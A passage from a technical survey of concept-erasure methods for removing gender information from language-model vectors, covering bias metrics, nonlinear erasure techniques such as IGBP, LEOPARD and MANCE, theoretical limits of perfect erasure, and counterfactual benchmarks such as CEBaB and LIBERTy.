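Statistical parity holds, but the classifier misses a third of the female nurses and none of the male ones. A perfect classifier would have no TPR gap, but it would violate statistical parity by labelling 60% of the women and 20% of the men as nurses. A classifier could satisfy both conditions by recognising half the nurses in each group, 30 women and 10 men, and wrongly labelling 20 other men as nurses only to equalise the totals.

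Hiding gender pushes predictions towards statistical parity, but most erasure experiments report the gap in true positive rates (TPR) between genders, which is a different measure of fairness. This mismatch is one reason why the TPR gap shrank but did not close after INLP, R-LACE and LEACE, and why it could rise again when researchers refitted the classifier after LEACE.

### Does bias in the vectors predict bias in applications?

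Much research on debiasing measures bias inside the representation and assumes that reducing it will also reduce bias in applications. *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias* (Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues, 2020) tested this assumption on hundreds of trained models. It measured bias inside the representation with the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT). WEAT takes each word's average similarity to male words, subtracts its average similarity to female words, and compares the results for two sets of words, such as career words and family words.

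They trained word2vec and fastText embeddings and altered them in both directions, to make them less biased or more biased. One method removed up to 5% of the training text, choosing sentences that fitted a stereotype or went against it. The other moved pairs of finished word vectors, such as "she" and "housekeeper", closer together or further apart. Each set of embeddings then went, frozen, into an application:

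- **Coreference resolution**, in which a system works out whom a pronoun refers to. The test sentences came from WinoBias, where the right answer sometimes contradicts a stereotype about occupations.
- **Hate speech detection** in English and Spanish tweets. The researchers labelled 10,000 English test tweets by the gender of the target, and the Spanish data marked abuse of women and of migrants.

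The measures of bias in the application were the gaps between groups in recall (the true positive rate) and precision (the share of positive answers that are correct).

No correlation held across all the experiments. The clearest was in coreference with word2vec, where WEAT had a moderate positive correlation with both gaps. With fastText, neither correlation was significant. For English hate speech, WEAT's correlation with the recall gap was positive when the researchers modified the vectors after training and negative when they changed the training text, so the two cancelled out. For gender in Spanish, no condition gave a positive correlation.

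The study does not test concept erasure directly. WEAT measures associations between chosen words, not whether an attacker can recover gender. The researchers also left out projection methods. They expected these methods to change WEAT scores without changing the applications, because Gonen and Goldberg had found that they leave the clusters of words in place.

Later studies qualified the result without overturning it. *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (2024) repeated the analysis with words taken from the application's own test data and found a moderate to high correlation for coreference, but still a weak or absent one for hate speech. Even embeddings with a WEAT score of zero left a difference of about 0.1 in F1, a score that combines precision and recall. *On the Intrinsic and Extrinsic Fairness Evaluation Metrics for Contextualized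 Language Representations* (2022) compared 19 language models like BERT and found no reliable correlation, even after correcting for mismatched measures and noisy data. Cabello, Jørgensen and Søgaard (2023), in *On the Independence of Association Bias and Empirical Fairness in Language Models*, argue that this is unsurprising because association bias and fairness can be independent.

### Fair answers from unchanged vectors

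Orgad, Goldfarb-Tarrant and Belinkov (2022), in *How Gender Debiasing Affects Internal Model Representations, and Why It Matters*, worked in the opposite direction, reducing bias in the application and measuring the effect on the representation. They fine-tuned RoBERTa on the original Bias in Bios biographies or one of three altered versions. *Scrubbing* deleted names and gendered words. *Subsampling* dropped biographies until every profession had equal numbers of women and men, and *oversampling* repeated biographies to achieve the same balance.

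They used *compression* to measure how easily a probe could extract gender from the representations. The probe learns from a growing part of the data and predicts gender in the next part at each stage. The better it predicts, the fewer bits it takes to record everyone's gender. A compression of 4 means a quarter of the bits that blind guessing would need, so a higher figure means gender is easier to extract.

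After the first test, they froze each encoder and retrained only the last layer on the original, unbalanced biographies. The table gives the correlation between a profession's TPR gap and its share of women, and the sum of the gaps in false positive rates (FPR). A profession's FPR is the share of people outside the profession whom the classifier places in it.

| Training data | Compression | TPR correlation, before → after retraining | FPR gaps, before → after retraining |
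|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.12 | 0.76 → 0.78 | 0.08 → 0.073 |
| Oversampled | 8.52 | 0.73 → 0.81 | 0.09 → 0.068 |
| Subsampled | 3.57 | 0.32 → 0.70 | 0.03 → 0.08 |
| Scrubbed | 1.70 | 0.70 → 0.71 | 0.06 → 0.06 |

Subsampling improved fairness the most at first, although gender remained almost as readable as before. Scrubbing hid gender far better but hardly changed the TPR correlation. Orgad and colleagues also used subsampled data to train only a last layer on frozen RoBERTa vectors, and the correlation was just 0.15. The encoder had not changed, so the last layer alone must have produced the fairer answers.

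Retraining on the original data undid most of the benefit of subsampling on these two measures. Orgad and colleagues call such debiasing superficial, because a new classifier can still use the gender information in the vectors if it helps prediction. But most of the benefit remained on another measure, which is how much the true professions differ between women and men whom the classifier placed in the same profession. The subsampled model scored 1.22 before retraining and 1.32 after, compared with more than 9 for the model trained on the original data.

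Readable gender was therefore a better guide to the retrained classifiers than to the first ones. R² gives the share of variation in a bias measure that a straight-line relation with compression accounts for:

| Task and bias measure | R² before retraining | R² after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Professions, TPR correlation | 0.046 | 0.304 |
| Professions, sum of TPR gaps | 0.049 | 0.449 |
| Professions, sum of FPR gaps | 0.353 | 0.046 |
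| Coreference, difference in F1 | 0.821 | 0.709 |

A version of WEAT for models like RoBERTa did much worse, with an R² of at most 0.079 on professions. But compression depends on the texts used to measure it. *Choose Your Lenses* (2022) reports that R² fell to 0.025 when researchers measured compression on WinoBias sentences instead of the application's own data.

In *Gender Encoding Patterns in Pretrained Language Model Representations*, Zakizadeh and Pilehvar (2025) found the same disconnect in BERT. Further training with more dropout improved BERT-base's scores on three bias benchmarks, yet compression at the last layer rose from 23.47 to 24.63. In BERT-large, training from the start on text with swapped gender terms lowered compression from 23.08 to 11.98, while adding such text afterwards lowered it only to 20.34. Fine-tuning on professions greatly reduced the gender information that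 could be read from every model. Zakizadeh and Pilehvar therefore suggest that much of a fine-tuned model's bias may lie in its final classification layer, which an edit to the encoder does not change.

The question is still open for newer systems. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026) notes that different measures of bias inside a model can disagree, and that one of them can change without the model's behaviour changing.

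### Removing stereotypes but keeping factual gender

All these methods treat any influence of gender as a fault, but gender is sometimes relevant to predicting the next word. A language model should predict "he" after "The king laughed because", but have no strong preference after "The salesperson laughed because". In *Dual Debiasing*, Limisiewicz, Mareček and Musil (2025) tried to keep the first kind of influence and remove the second.

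Limisiewicz and colleagues' method, 2DAMA, applies a variant of LEACE to the weights of a model's middle and upper layers. They collected vectors for 219 professions that people associate with one gender, and for 13 pairs such as "king" and "queen" whose gender is part of their meaning. Plain LEACE would erase the stereotypical signal and leave the factual one intact if the two occupied directions at right angles and were independent of each other given the vector. They consider these conditions unlikely to hold in a real model, so 2DAMA keeps a direction if its covariance with stereotypes is small compared with its covariance with factual gender.

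In Llama 2 13B, each edited layer lost about 99% of its covariance with gender stereotypes and kept 31% to 46% of its covariance with factual gender. The effect on behaviour was measured using the probability of "he" minus that of "she" after each prompt. A regression estimated how strongly stereotypes and factual gender each influenced this difference.

| Llama 2 13B | Influence of stereotypes | Influence of factual gender |
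|---|---|---|
| No edit | 0.244 | 0.322 |
| LEACE variant alone | 0.098 | 0.159 |
| 2DAMA | 0.119 | 0.206 |

2DAMA kept more factual gender information than LEACE alone but left slightly more stereotype. Neither edit separated the two cleanly. After 2DAMA, stereotypes still had about half their original influence on the pronouns, even though their covariance with the edited layers had almost disappeared. The edits covered only about a third of the layers, so the remaining influence may have come from the rest of the network.

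The benefit of keeping factual gender was clearer in translation, where German and Czech nouns show a person's gender. Limisiewicz and colleagues measured the gap in how accurately a model inflected profession nouns for men and for women. For German, LEACE alone widened the gap from 3.7 to 10.0 points, while 2DAMA left it at 3.3. For Czech, both edits widened it, from 2.1 points to 17.7 with LEACE alone and 14.6 with 2DAMA.

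Veloso and Schütze (2026), in *GKnow*, give one reason that factual and stereotyped gender are hard to separate. In Llama-3.1-8B, they switched off the 50 neurons that contributed most to stereotyped predictions. The probability of the stereotyped answer fell from 68% to 47%, but the probability of the correct answer to factual prompts also fell, from 91% to 80%. They also found that the parts of the network that produce stereotyped predictions could do some of the factual tasks on their own.

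Separating factual gender from stereotypes also requires someone to decide which is which, because this cannot be determined from the vectors. Veloso and Schütze count first names as factual gender, but acknowledge that a name can be a poor guide to a person's gender. Stereotypes vary between countries, and Limisiewicz and colleagues note that "doctor" has male associations in English, although women make up more than 70% of doctors in Latvia, Lithuania and Estonia.

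Whether gender should affect the output also depends on the task. If Nancy Lee's biography is translated into German, "she" should determine the form of the word for "nurse", but if a recruiter's classifier is applied to the same biography, "she" should not affect the profession it predicts. If both tasks share an encoder, an edit to it would get one of them wrong. To get both right, the unwanted influence would have to be removed only in the classifier.

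## 2022 to 2026: what nonlinear classifiers can still recover

An edit inside an encoder has a further weakness because the layers after it are nonlinear and can use differences that the edit leaves in place. LEACE and similar methods give women and men the same average vector, but the two groups can still differ in other ways.

### A ring and its centre

Suppose four women have the vectors (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), and four men all have (0, 0). Both groups average (0, 0), so the vectors linearly guard gender and LEACE leaves them unchanged. But a nonlinear classifier can still recover gender by adding the absolute values of the two numbers, which gives 1 for every woman and 0 for every man.

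A network with one hidden layer of four units can compute this sum from a vector (x, y). The units receive x, −x, y and −y, and each outputs its input if positive and zero otherwise. BERT's layers contain similar hidden units, so a later layer could recover gender after an earlier one is edited.

The groups on the ring differ in variance, since the women's vectors vary and the men's do not. Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar (2026) point out in *MANCE* that LEACE leaves such differences in place. They tested it on biographies from Bias in Bios, using vectors from the middle layers of 13 language models. After LEACE, a small neural network recovered gender with 74.3% accuracy on average, compared with 53.9% for always guessing the more common gender. When they deleted the two directions in which the groups' variances differed most, accuracy fell only to 68.7%, so the vectors must also have encoded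 gender in more complicated ways.

### Erasure with kernels

Ravfogel, Vargas and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Concept Erasure in Kernel Space*, extended R-LACE, a game between a predictor and a projection, to curved boundaries. They ran the game on a longer list of features computed from each vector. A kernel is a formula that gives the dot product of two such lists without computing the lists.

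For example, squaring the dot product of two vectors is the same as replacing each vector (x, y) with (x², √2xy, y²) and taking the dot product of the results. In the ring example, every woman becomes (1, 0, 0) or (0, 0, 1) and every man becomes (0, 0, 0), so a linear classifier can separate them. Deleting the direction between the two group averages moves the women to (0.5, 0, −0.5) or (−0.5, 0, 0.5). The averages are now equal, and no linear predictor that uses these features can do better than a constant guess. But the women still lie on either side of the men, and a kernel that uses higher powers would separate the two groups again.

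The same limit appeared on real data. *Shielded Representations* reports that kernel erasure did not protect against other nonlinear classifiers, or even against the same kernel with different settings. After erasure on GloVe embeddings, a nonlinear SVM still recovered gender with 96.2% accuracy.

### Moving each vector to the boundary

*Shielded Representations* replaces the kernel with neural networks, which can learn the shape of the boundary. Its method, iterative gradient-based projection (IGBP), trains a network f whose output is positive for one gender and negative for the other. It then moves every vector towards the boundary, where f(x) = 0 and the network has no preference:

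x ← x − f(x) ∇f(x) / ‖∇f(x)‖²

The gradient ∇f(x) is the direction in which f rises fastest. For a linear classifier, this direction is the same everywhere, and the formula becomes INLP's projection. For a network with a curved boundary, it varies, so different vectors move in different directions. IGBP then trains a new network on the edited vectors and repeats the step.

The step comes from the loss ½f(x)². Cross-entropy would be a poor choice because it multiplies the gradient by 1 − p, where p is the probability that the network gives to the person's true gender. If p is 0.99, the multiplier is only 0.01, so the vectors that reveal gender most clearly would hardly move. IGBP's loss instead multiplies the gradient by f(x), which has an absolute value of 4.6 for the same person.

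The researchers tested IGBP on the CLS vectors of biographies, using an attacker with two hidden layers of 512 units. IGBP's own networks had only one hidden layer.

| BERT | Edit | Gender accuracy | Profession accuracy | TPR gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | None | 99.3% | 79.9% | 0.156 |
| Frozen | INLP | 95.8% | 75.7% | 0.135 |
| Frozen | R-LACE | 98.6% | 79.8% | 0.135 |
| Frozen | Kernel erasure | 97.4% | 78.2% | 0.137 |
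| Frozen | IGBP | 69.7% | 78.8% | 0.099 |
| Fine-tuned | None | 98.5% | 85.2% | 0.135 |
| Fine-tuned | R-LACE | 98.3% | 85.1% | 0.129 |
| Fine-tuned | IGBP | 65.5% | 83.7% | 0.096 |

The linear edits and kernel erasure barely hindered this attacker. IGBP hindered it much more, but the attacker still predicted gender well above chance. IGBP also reduced the TPR gap in fine-tuned BERT, while R-LACE hardly changed it. This suggests that part of the gap depended on information that linear edits leave behind.

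On tweets encoded with DeepMoji instead of BERT, IGBP reduced the attacker's accuracy at predicting race from 75.7% to 56.5% and the TPR gap from 0.302 to 0.092. Sentiment accuracy fell by only one percentage point. After kernel erasure, the attacker could still predict race with 73.6% accuracy.

### Deleting components that reveal gender

*TaCo* (Jourdan, Béthune and colleagues, 2023) tries to remove gender information from a classifier's last-layer vectors. It summarises the vectors with 20 components, using a standard technique such as singular value decomposition. It then trains one network to predict gender from these components and another to predict occupation, and randomly weakens each component to measure how much each prediction varies. It deletes the components that matter most for gender relative to occupation, and trains a new occupation classifier on the rest.

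In RoBERTa, one component had an importance of 32% for gender and 5% for occupation, and mainly reflected words like "she" and "his". Another had 12% for gender and 33% for occupation, and mainly reflected whether someone was a professor.

Jourdan and colleagues say that no model can recover the deleted information. This is true of the deleted components, but the remaining ones may also carry gender. They acknowledge that some components may encode both gender and occupation. In the ring example, deleting the first number leaves two of the women with second numbers of 1 and −1, while every man has 0, so an attacker can still identify half of the women.

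The TaCo paper tested RoBERTa, DeBERTa, T5 and DistilBERT (a smaller model trained to imitate BERT), but not BERT itself. When the methods reduced occupation accuracy by similar amounts, a two-layer network recovered less gender information after TaCo than after INLP, R-LACE or LEACE. The paper calculated that a person's true occupation alone predicts gender with 62% accuracy, so an edit that pushes gender accuracy below 62% must lose some information about occupation.

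### Matching whole distributions

Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025), in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, try to make the whole distribution of women's vectors match that of men's. Their method, LEOPARD, learns an orthogonal projection that keeps a chosen number of dimensions. It minimises a quantity called the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), whose square is

(average similarity between women) + (average similarity between men) − 2 × (average similarity between a woman and a man)

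They measure similarity by exp(−d²/2σ²), where d is the distance between two vectors and σ sets the scale. With this measure, the MMD is zero only if the two distributions are identical. On the ring, with σ = 1 and each person also compared with themselves, it gives 0.468 + 1 − 2 × 0.607 = 0.254. The MMD therefore detects a difference that does not appear in the group averages.

A projection may have to delete a great deal to remove such a difference, and on the ring it would have to delete both numbers. Saillenfest and Lemberger had to delete most of BERT's 768 dimensions to bring gender accuracy close to the 53.5% expected from guessing. They applied LEACE first because training on the MMD alone missed some strong linear signals. Keeping 150 dimensions reduced gender accuracy from 99.4% to 55.9% and profession accuracy from 80.0% to 65.5%. Keeping 50 reduced both accuracies to 54.1%.

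FaRM and KRaM, two methods that predate LEOPARD, train networks to spread out the vectors within each gender. With BERT, FaRM left 58.8% accuracy for gender and 55.6% for profession, while KRaM left 56.4% and 51.4%. LEOPARD with 150 dimensions left lower gender accuracy and higher profession accuracy than either. But a probe used more bits to record everyone's gender after FaRM or KRaM, so they hid gender better by that measure. They also did better on tweets encoded with DeepMoji, where both reduced race accuracy from 88.0% to 53.7% and kept sentiment accuracy at 73.9%, while LEOPARD with 15 dimensions reached 57.2% and 70.2%.

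The predictions still differed by gender even when gender accuracy was close to chance. For each profession, Saillenfest and Lemberger compared the shares of women and men for whom a non-linear classifier predicted it, then added up the absolute differences. The sum was 0.57 for the original vectors and 0.29 with 50 dimensions. With a sum of 0.29 and equal numbers of women and men, someone who saw only the predicted professions could guess gender with 57% accuracy. The TPR gap fell from 0.156 to 0.082, but profession accuracy also fell by about 25 points.

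### Obliviator and MANCE

Obliviator (Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti, 2025) trains a network to edit vectors so that they are as independent of gender as possible. It measures dependence with the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), which compares pairs of people and is high if those with similar vectors tend to have the same gender. With a suitable kernel, HSIC is zero only if the vectors and gender are independent. To preserve other information, Obliviator also tries to keep the HSIC between the edited and original vectors high. A supervised version does the same for the main-task label.

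Simai and colleagues tested Obliviator on BERT. When gender could be predicted with about 56% accuracy, profession could also be predicted with about 56% accuracy, or 61% with the supervised version. Avitan and colleagues note another limitation. Obliviator can change the vector's number of dimensions, and the rest of the model may then be unable to process it.

Avitan and colleagues designed MANCE to do less damage to other information. They assume that the vectors of real texts lie close to a curved surface with far fewer dimensions than the full space, called a manifold. An edit that moves a vector off this surface may damage whatever else the vector encodes. MANCE therefore repeats these steps for each vector:

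1. Find the nearest unedited vectors, and compute the main directions in which they vary.
2. Take the gradient of a neural network that predicts the attribute, and keep only the part along those directions, giving more weight to directions with more variation.
3. Reduce the vector's component along the resulting direction, moving it by at most 10% of the average distance to its neighbours.

The strongest version first applies LEACE and deletes the two directions in which the groups' variances differ most. Across the 13 language models, it reduced accuracy in predicting gender to 53.9%, the same as guessing, and lowered profession accuracy by only 1.4 points on average. When Avitan and colleagues allowed profession accuracy to fall by up to 5 points, this version reduced gender accuracy to chance on 12 of the 13 models, while Obliviator did so on none. A similar method that wasn't restricted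 to local directions did much worse.

These results look better than any of the BERT results, but they are not directly comparable. Avitan and colleagues did not test BERT, and they used only 12,000 biographies. Their attacker was small and trained for at most 200 steps. In many cases, its accuracy equalled the share of the more common gender, which it could achieve by predicting that gender for everyone. The researchers also used the test scores they report to choose when to stop each edit, which biases those scores downward.

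### One model for erasure and steering

In October 2026 Simai and colleagues introduced a simpler way to preserve everything except the attribute. An encoder e turns a BERT vector x into a code of 512 numbers, and a decoder d tries to reconstruct x from the code and the person's gender c. Training minimises

‖x − d(e(x), c)‖² + λ HSIC(e(x), c)

The decoder receives the person's gender separately, so the code does not need to include it. The first term rewards the encoder for keeping everything else the decoder needs, and the second term penalises it for keeping gender. A classifier then uses the code in place of the original vector.

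The same model can also change the attribute, which researchers call *steering*. To convert a woman's vector into a man's, it encodes the vector and passes the code to the decoder with the label "man".

Simai and colleagues edited frozen BERT vectors without using profession labels. They report about 74% accuracy in predicting profession from the edited vectors and about 56% in predicting gender, where guessing gave about 54%. The table compares these results with others on frozen BERT vectors.

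| Method | Gender accuracy | Profession accuracy | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| IGBP | 69.7% | 78.8% | *Shielded Representations* |
| FaRM | 58.8% | 55.6% | Saillenfest and Lemberger |
| KRaM | 56.4% | 51.4% | Saillenfest and Lemberger |
| LEOPARD, 150 dimensions | 55.9% | 65.5% | Saillenfest and Lemberger |
| Obliviator | about 56% | about 56% | Simai and colleagues |
| Obliviator, supervised | about 56% | about 61% | Simai and colleagues |
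| Encoder and decoder | about 56% | about 74% | Simai and colleagues |

The attackers differ between sources, so small differences in gender accuracy mean little. Simai and colleagues used networks with five hidden layers and recorded the result of the most successful of three attackers. They also reported only the best of five training runs for each method, so a typical run may do worse. Still, the 13-point advantage over supervised Obliviator is too large to ignore, and both methods were tested the same way.

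Hiding an attribute from an attacker may not be enough if the attacker can reverse the edit. Simai and colleagues tested this with toxicity instead of gender, using vectors from the language model Qwen2.5-7B. One edit gave the vectors of toxic and non-toxic prompts the same averages and covariances. Accuracy at detecting toxicity was 86.8% before the edit and 71.3% with new classifiers after it. When the researchers reversed the edit, accuracy rose to 84.9%. Their own edit has no inverse, and accuracy after it was 77.1%.

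### What a projection does to a whole dataset

Someone might try to hide gender in a set of vectors by fitting a projection to the whole set and publishing the result. Johansson (2024) shows in *What Happens to a Dataset Transformed by a Projection-based Concept Removal Method?* that the gender labels can then be recovered from the published vectors, even if the original vectors contained no information about them.

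The proof concerns mean projection. Suppose that after the projection, two women have the values 3 and −3 and two men have 1 and −1, so both groups average zero. If the woman at 3 is left out, the women's average becomes −3 and the men's stays at zero, so a classifier that picks the nearest average labels her a man. The same happens when anyone else is left out, because removing a person shifts their group's average away from them. The only exception is a person exactly at their group's average, who is equally close to both averages. For everyone else, someone who knew all the other labels could recover the missing one by reversing the classifier's answer.

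Johansson found a similar pattern after applying INLP to word counts and BERT vectors of reviews labelled positive or negative. After a few rounds, classifiers scored below chance on reviews they had not been trained on. Reviews also tended to lie closest to reviews with the opposite label.

Because of this pattern, an *anti-clustering* algorithm can recover the grouping without any labels. It divides the vectors into two groups so that the members of each group are as different from one another as possible. This often reconstructed the original grouping perfectly, especially when there were many more dimensions than examples, but it does not show which group is positive.

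The MMD between positive and negative reviews fell with each round, even though the data became more informative about the labels. A small MMD in the data used to fit an edit is therefore weak evidence that the edit removed the information.

The problem does not arise if researchers fit the projection on separate data. It also matters less when the only goal is a classifier that does not rely on the attribute. But Johansson warns against treating projection as a way to protect privacy, and against using the edited vectors in statistical methods that assume independent observations. Some methods for estimating causal effects from text make this assumption.

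### How much a perfect edit can keep

Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) studied the limits of erasure in *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure*. They used information theory to ask how much of the original information a representation can retain if it reveals nothing about a concept, and what the data must be like to reach that limit. Simai and colleagues prove a bound of this kind. If an edit computes Z from the original vector X, and Z is independent of the attribute C, then

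I(X; Z) = H(X | C) − H(X | Z, C)

The left side is the information Z retains about X, in bits. Its upper limit is H(X | C), the uncertainty about X that remains once the attribute is known. The last term is the uncertainty that remains once Z is also known. It is zero if a decoder can reconstruct X perfectly from Z and C, which is why Simai and colleagues train their model to reconstruct the vectors.

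The limit can make it impossible to keep all the information about the main task. In the earlier example of nurses and surgeons, 40% of people are female nurses, 40% are male surgeons, 10% are male nurses and 10% are female surgeons. If the vector encodes only gender and profession, H(X | C) is 0.72 bits, but profession carries 1 bit of information. No edit can therefore hide gender perfectly and keep all the information about profession.

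One edit keeps as much information as the limit allows by recording only whether a person's profession is the more common one for their gender. The answer is "yes" for 80% of women and 80% of men, so it gives no information about gender. It also gives no information about profession, because half of the people with a "yes" are nurses and half are surgeons, and the same is true of those with a "no".

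Adding randomness gives a more useful result. Suppose an edit labels each person with their profession, but gives the wrong label to a random 37.5% of female nurses and 37.5% of male surgeons. It then labels half of the women and half of the men as nurses, and 70% of all labels are correct. No edit whose labels are independent of gender can be more accurate here, because 80% of women and only 20% of men are nurses. In real vectors, other details about a person could take the place of randomness.

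Simai and colleagues' guarantee of perfect erasure assumes that the attribute is independent of everything else worth keeping, which is not true of gender and profession. They tested what happens when this assumption fails by simulating an attribute that depended, to varying degrees, on one of three other numbers. Their edit hid the attribute at every degree of dependence, but it lost more information about that number as the dependence grew. It preserved the other two numbers almost perfectly.

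Hiding gender from every possible classifier is also much harder than hiding it from linear ones. LEACE needs only averages and covariances, which a sample can estimate well. A perfect edit must make the distributions of representations identical for the two genders, and no realistic sample covers a space of 768 dimensions densely enough to check this. Belrose and colleagues conjecture in *LEACE* that general non-linear erasure is intractable. Experiments can show only that the particular classifiers tested fail to recover gender.

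### Perfect erasure and causal effects

An edit can prevent every attacker from inferring gender and still leave gender with a causal effect. In the example with random changes, nobody can infer gender from the answers. Yet the answer is "nurse" for every male nurse but only 62.5% of female nurses, and for 37.5% of male surgeons but no female surgeons. With profession held fixed, being a woman therefore lowers the chance of the answer "nurse" by 37.5 percentage points.

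A classifier that used profession directly would not have had this effect. As with LEACE, whether the average total effect is zero depends on why gender and profession are correlated. Stronger erasure does not solve this problem, because it too removes a statistical association regardless of its cause.

Steering, which replaces one value of the attribute with another, is closer to a causal question, but a classifier cannot verify that the new vector is the right one. In their simulation, Simai and colleagues knew which vector each example would have had with a different value of the attribute. As the dependence grew, the average squared error of their converted vectors rose from 0.011 to 0.206, compared with about 1.5 for leaving the vectors unchanged. Yet a classifier trained on the original vectors assigned every converted vector to the intended value at every level of dependence.

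## 2022 to 2026: erasure tested against known counterfactuals

In a simulation, researchers know which vector a person would have had with a different gender, so they can check an edit against it. For real texts, they need another reference. Neither an attacker's score nor the change in output after erasure can serve as one. The score measures how well an attacker can recover gender, not how much a classifier's output depends on it, and the change in output is the estimate being tested.

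Since 2022, researchers have tested erasure in three ways. One is to ask people to write a second version of a text in which only the concept differs. Another is to generate both versions from a causal model whose equations the researchers chose. The third is to leave the text unchanged and use separately trained probes to test whether an edit to the vector changed the target property and nothing else.

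### Restaurant reviews with one aspect changed

For *CEBaB*, Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022) paid crowd workers to rewrite restaurant reviews so that one aspect (food, service, ambiance or noise) changed and the rest stayed the same. Each aspect could be positive, negative or unknown (not mentioned in the review). They started with 2,299 reviews from the booking site OpenTable and ended with 15,089 texts. Five other workers labelled the aspects in each text, and five gave it a star rating. For 99% of the edits, a majority of the labellers agreed that the aspect now had the intended value.

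In the toy example, a review that praises the lobster and decor but complains about a rude waiter gets 4 stars. If the review calls the lobster terrible instead, it gets 2 stars, and if it doesn't mention the lobster, it gets 3.

Abraham and colleagues fine-tuned BERT to predict the stars. The reference effect of a change is then a simple subtraction:

effect = f(rewritten review) − f(original review)

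where f gives one probability for each rating. Suppose there were only three ratings, and the rewrite moved BERT's probabilities from (0.2, 0.3, 0.5) to (0.7, 0.2, 0.1). The effect is (0.5, −0.1, −0.4). A method that estimates (0.25, −0.05, −0.2) has the direction exactly right but only half the size. The researchers therefore scored each method three times: on direction alone, on size alone, and on both together.

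The study compared INLP, CausaLM and several other methods with a crude baseline. To estimate the effect of changing the food to bad, the baseline finds a different real review with bad food and the same labels for the other aspects, then takes the difference between BERT's outputs for the two reviews. This baseline was the best at estimating the direction and size of the effect together. INLP tied with the best method on direction alone, and CausaLM did worse than the baseline.

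INLP's ranking above CausaLM is surprising, because CausaLM had come much closer to the true effects on template sentences. But the two experiments measured different things. The earlier one compared only the sizes of the effects, and INLP may get the direction right and the size wrong. Abraham and colleagues suggest another reason, that INLP edits the vectors of the model under study, whereas CausaLM trains a second model. The baseline also had an advantage over both methods, since it used predicted labels for every aspect and was given the change whose effect it had to estimate.

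INLP and CausaLM both remove a concept, so they can only estimate the effect of changing it to "unknown". The table shows the average effect of changing the food, in stars.

| Change in food | People's ratings | BERT's predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Negative to positive | +1.84 | +1.90 |
| Negative to unknown | +1.37 | +1.00 |
| Positive to unknown | −1.02 | −0.82 |

Perfectly erasing food from a negative review would raise BERT's rating by 1.00, while switching the food from bad to good raises it by 1.90. Using the first figure as the effect of food quality would therefore understate that effect by almost half.

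### Did the edit change only its target?

Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, checked the edited vectors themselves. They used BERT and sentences such as "The boy with the keys ___ the door", in which the missing verb must agree with "boy". The edits targeted the number of the subject (singular or plural) and were meant to leave alone the number of the noun just before the gap, here "keys".

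They edited BERT's vector for the missing word and gave it to *validation probes*, classifiers they had trained on separate sentences in which the subject's grammatical number was uncorrelated with the other noun's. Before any edit, these probes recognised the subject's number with 99.4% accuracy and the other noun's with 88.4%.

*Completeness* measures how close the probe's output for the target comes to what the edit should produce. After a switch to plural, the probe should give "plural" a probability of 1. After an erasure, it should give both values 0.5. With d for the distance between the actual and the ideal probabilities (half the sum of the absolute differences) and k for the number of values,

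completeness of a switch = 1 − d

completeness of an erasure = 1 − d × k/(k − 1)

If the probe still gives "singular" 0.9 after an erasure, d is 0.4 and completeness is 1 − 0.4 × 2 = 0.2. *Selectivity* compares the probe's output for the other noun before and after the edit, and equals 1 if nothing changed. *Reliability* is the harmonic mean of the two:

reliability = 2 × completeness × selectivity / (completeness + selectivity)

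The harmonic mean is low if either score is low. For example, an edit that does nothing is perfectly selective, but its reliability is close to zero, so its harmonic mean is low.

Canby and colleagues tested two erasure methods, INLP and R-LACE, and four methods that switch the attribute's value. One of the four was AlterRep, the method from the relative-clause study. The other three train a small neural network to recognise whether the subject is singular or plural, then use its gradient to change the vector until the network gives the opposite answer. They limit how much each entry in the vector can change. The table gives each method's scores at BERT's last layer, using the edit strength that maximised reliability.

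| Method | Kind of edit | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlterRep | Linear switch | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| FGSM | Gradient switch | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| AutoAttack | Gradient switch | 0.84 | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| PGD | Gradient switch | 0.73 | 0.39 | 0.51 |
| INLP | Erasure | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| R-LACE | Erasure | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |

No method was reliable at every layer. The gradient methods did best in layers 1 to 9 and AlterRep in layers 10 to 12, while the two erasure methods came last in nearly every layer. Switching the attribute also had clearer effects on BERT's answers than erasing it. Before any edit, BERT ranked the correct verb form higher in 98.6% of the test sentences. After AlterRep, at most of the strengths tested, it almost always ranked the wrong form higher.

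In this experiment, AlterRep and INLP used the same classifiers and therefore the same directions, so the gap between 0.83 and 0.46 must come from what each method did with them. Canby and colleagues' explanation is that the switched vector corresponds to a possible sentence, with "boys" for "boy", but no English sentence has a subject that is neither singular nor plural. An erased vector is therefore unlike any input that the probes or BERT's later layers have received before.

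The low completeness scores suggest that erased vectors are a strange input for an unchanged model, and amnesic probing relies on feeding them to one. The scores do not show that INLP and R-LACE failed to hide the subject's number from an attacker, because the validation probes were not retrained on edited vectors. The researchers wanted to know what an unchanged model would detect in those vectors. If a probe gave "singular" a probability of 0.9 for every erased vector, its output would contain no information about number, yet completeness would still be only 0.2.

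The switching methods also changed information they were not meant to change. AlterRep was less selective than INLP, so some of the change in the verbs BERT predicted could have come from altered information about the other noun.

### Texts from a known causal model

People who rewrite a review to create a counterfactual have to guess how the rest of it would have changed. Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026) avoided this in *LIBERTy* by specifying the causal model themselves. They built three datasets: interviews with nurses, for predicting exposure to violence at work; medical forum posts, for predicting a disease; and personal statements, for predicting a job applicant's quality.

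In the nurse data, one equation assigns a hospital department:

department = round(0.5 × gender + 0.4 × race + 0.4 + ε)

The result stays within 0 to 3, where 1 is intensive care and 2 is psychiatry. Gender is 1 for men and 0 for women, race is a code from 0 to 3, and ε is a random term. One published example is James, an African American man (race code 0) who works in psychiatry. If his ε was 0.8, the equation gives round(1.7) = 2. To find the counterfactual, the program keeps ε, sets gender to 0 and gets round(1.2) = 1, so his female counterpart works in intensive care, as in the published example.

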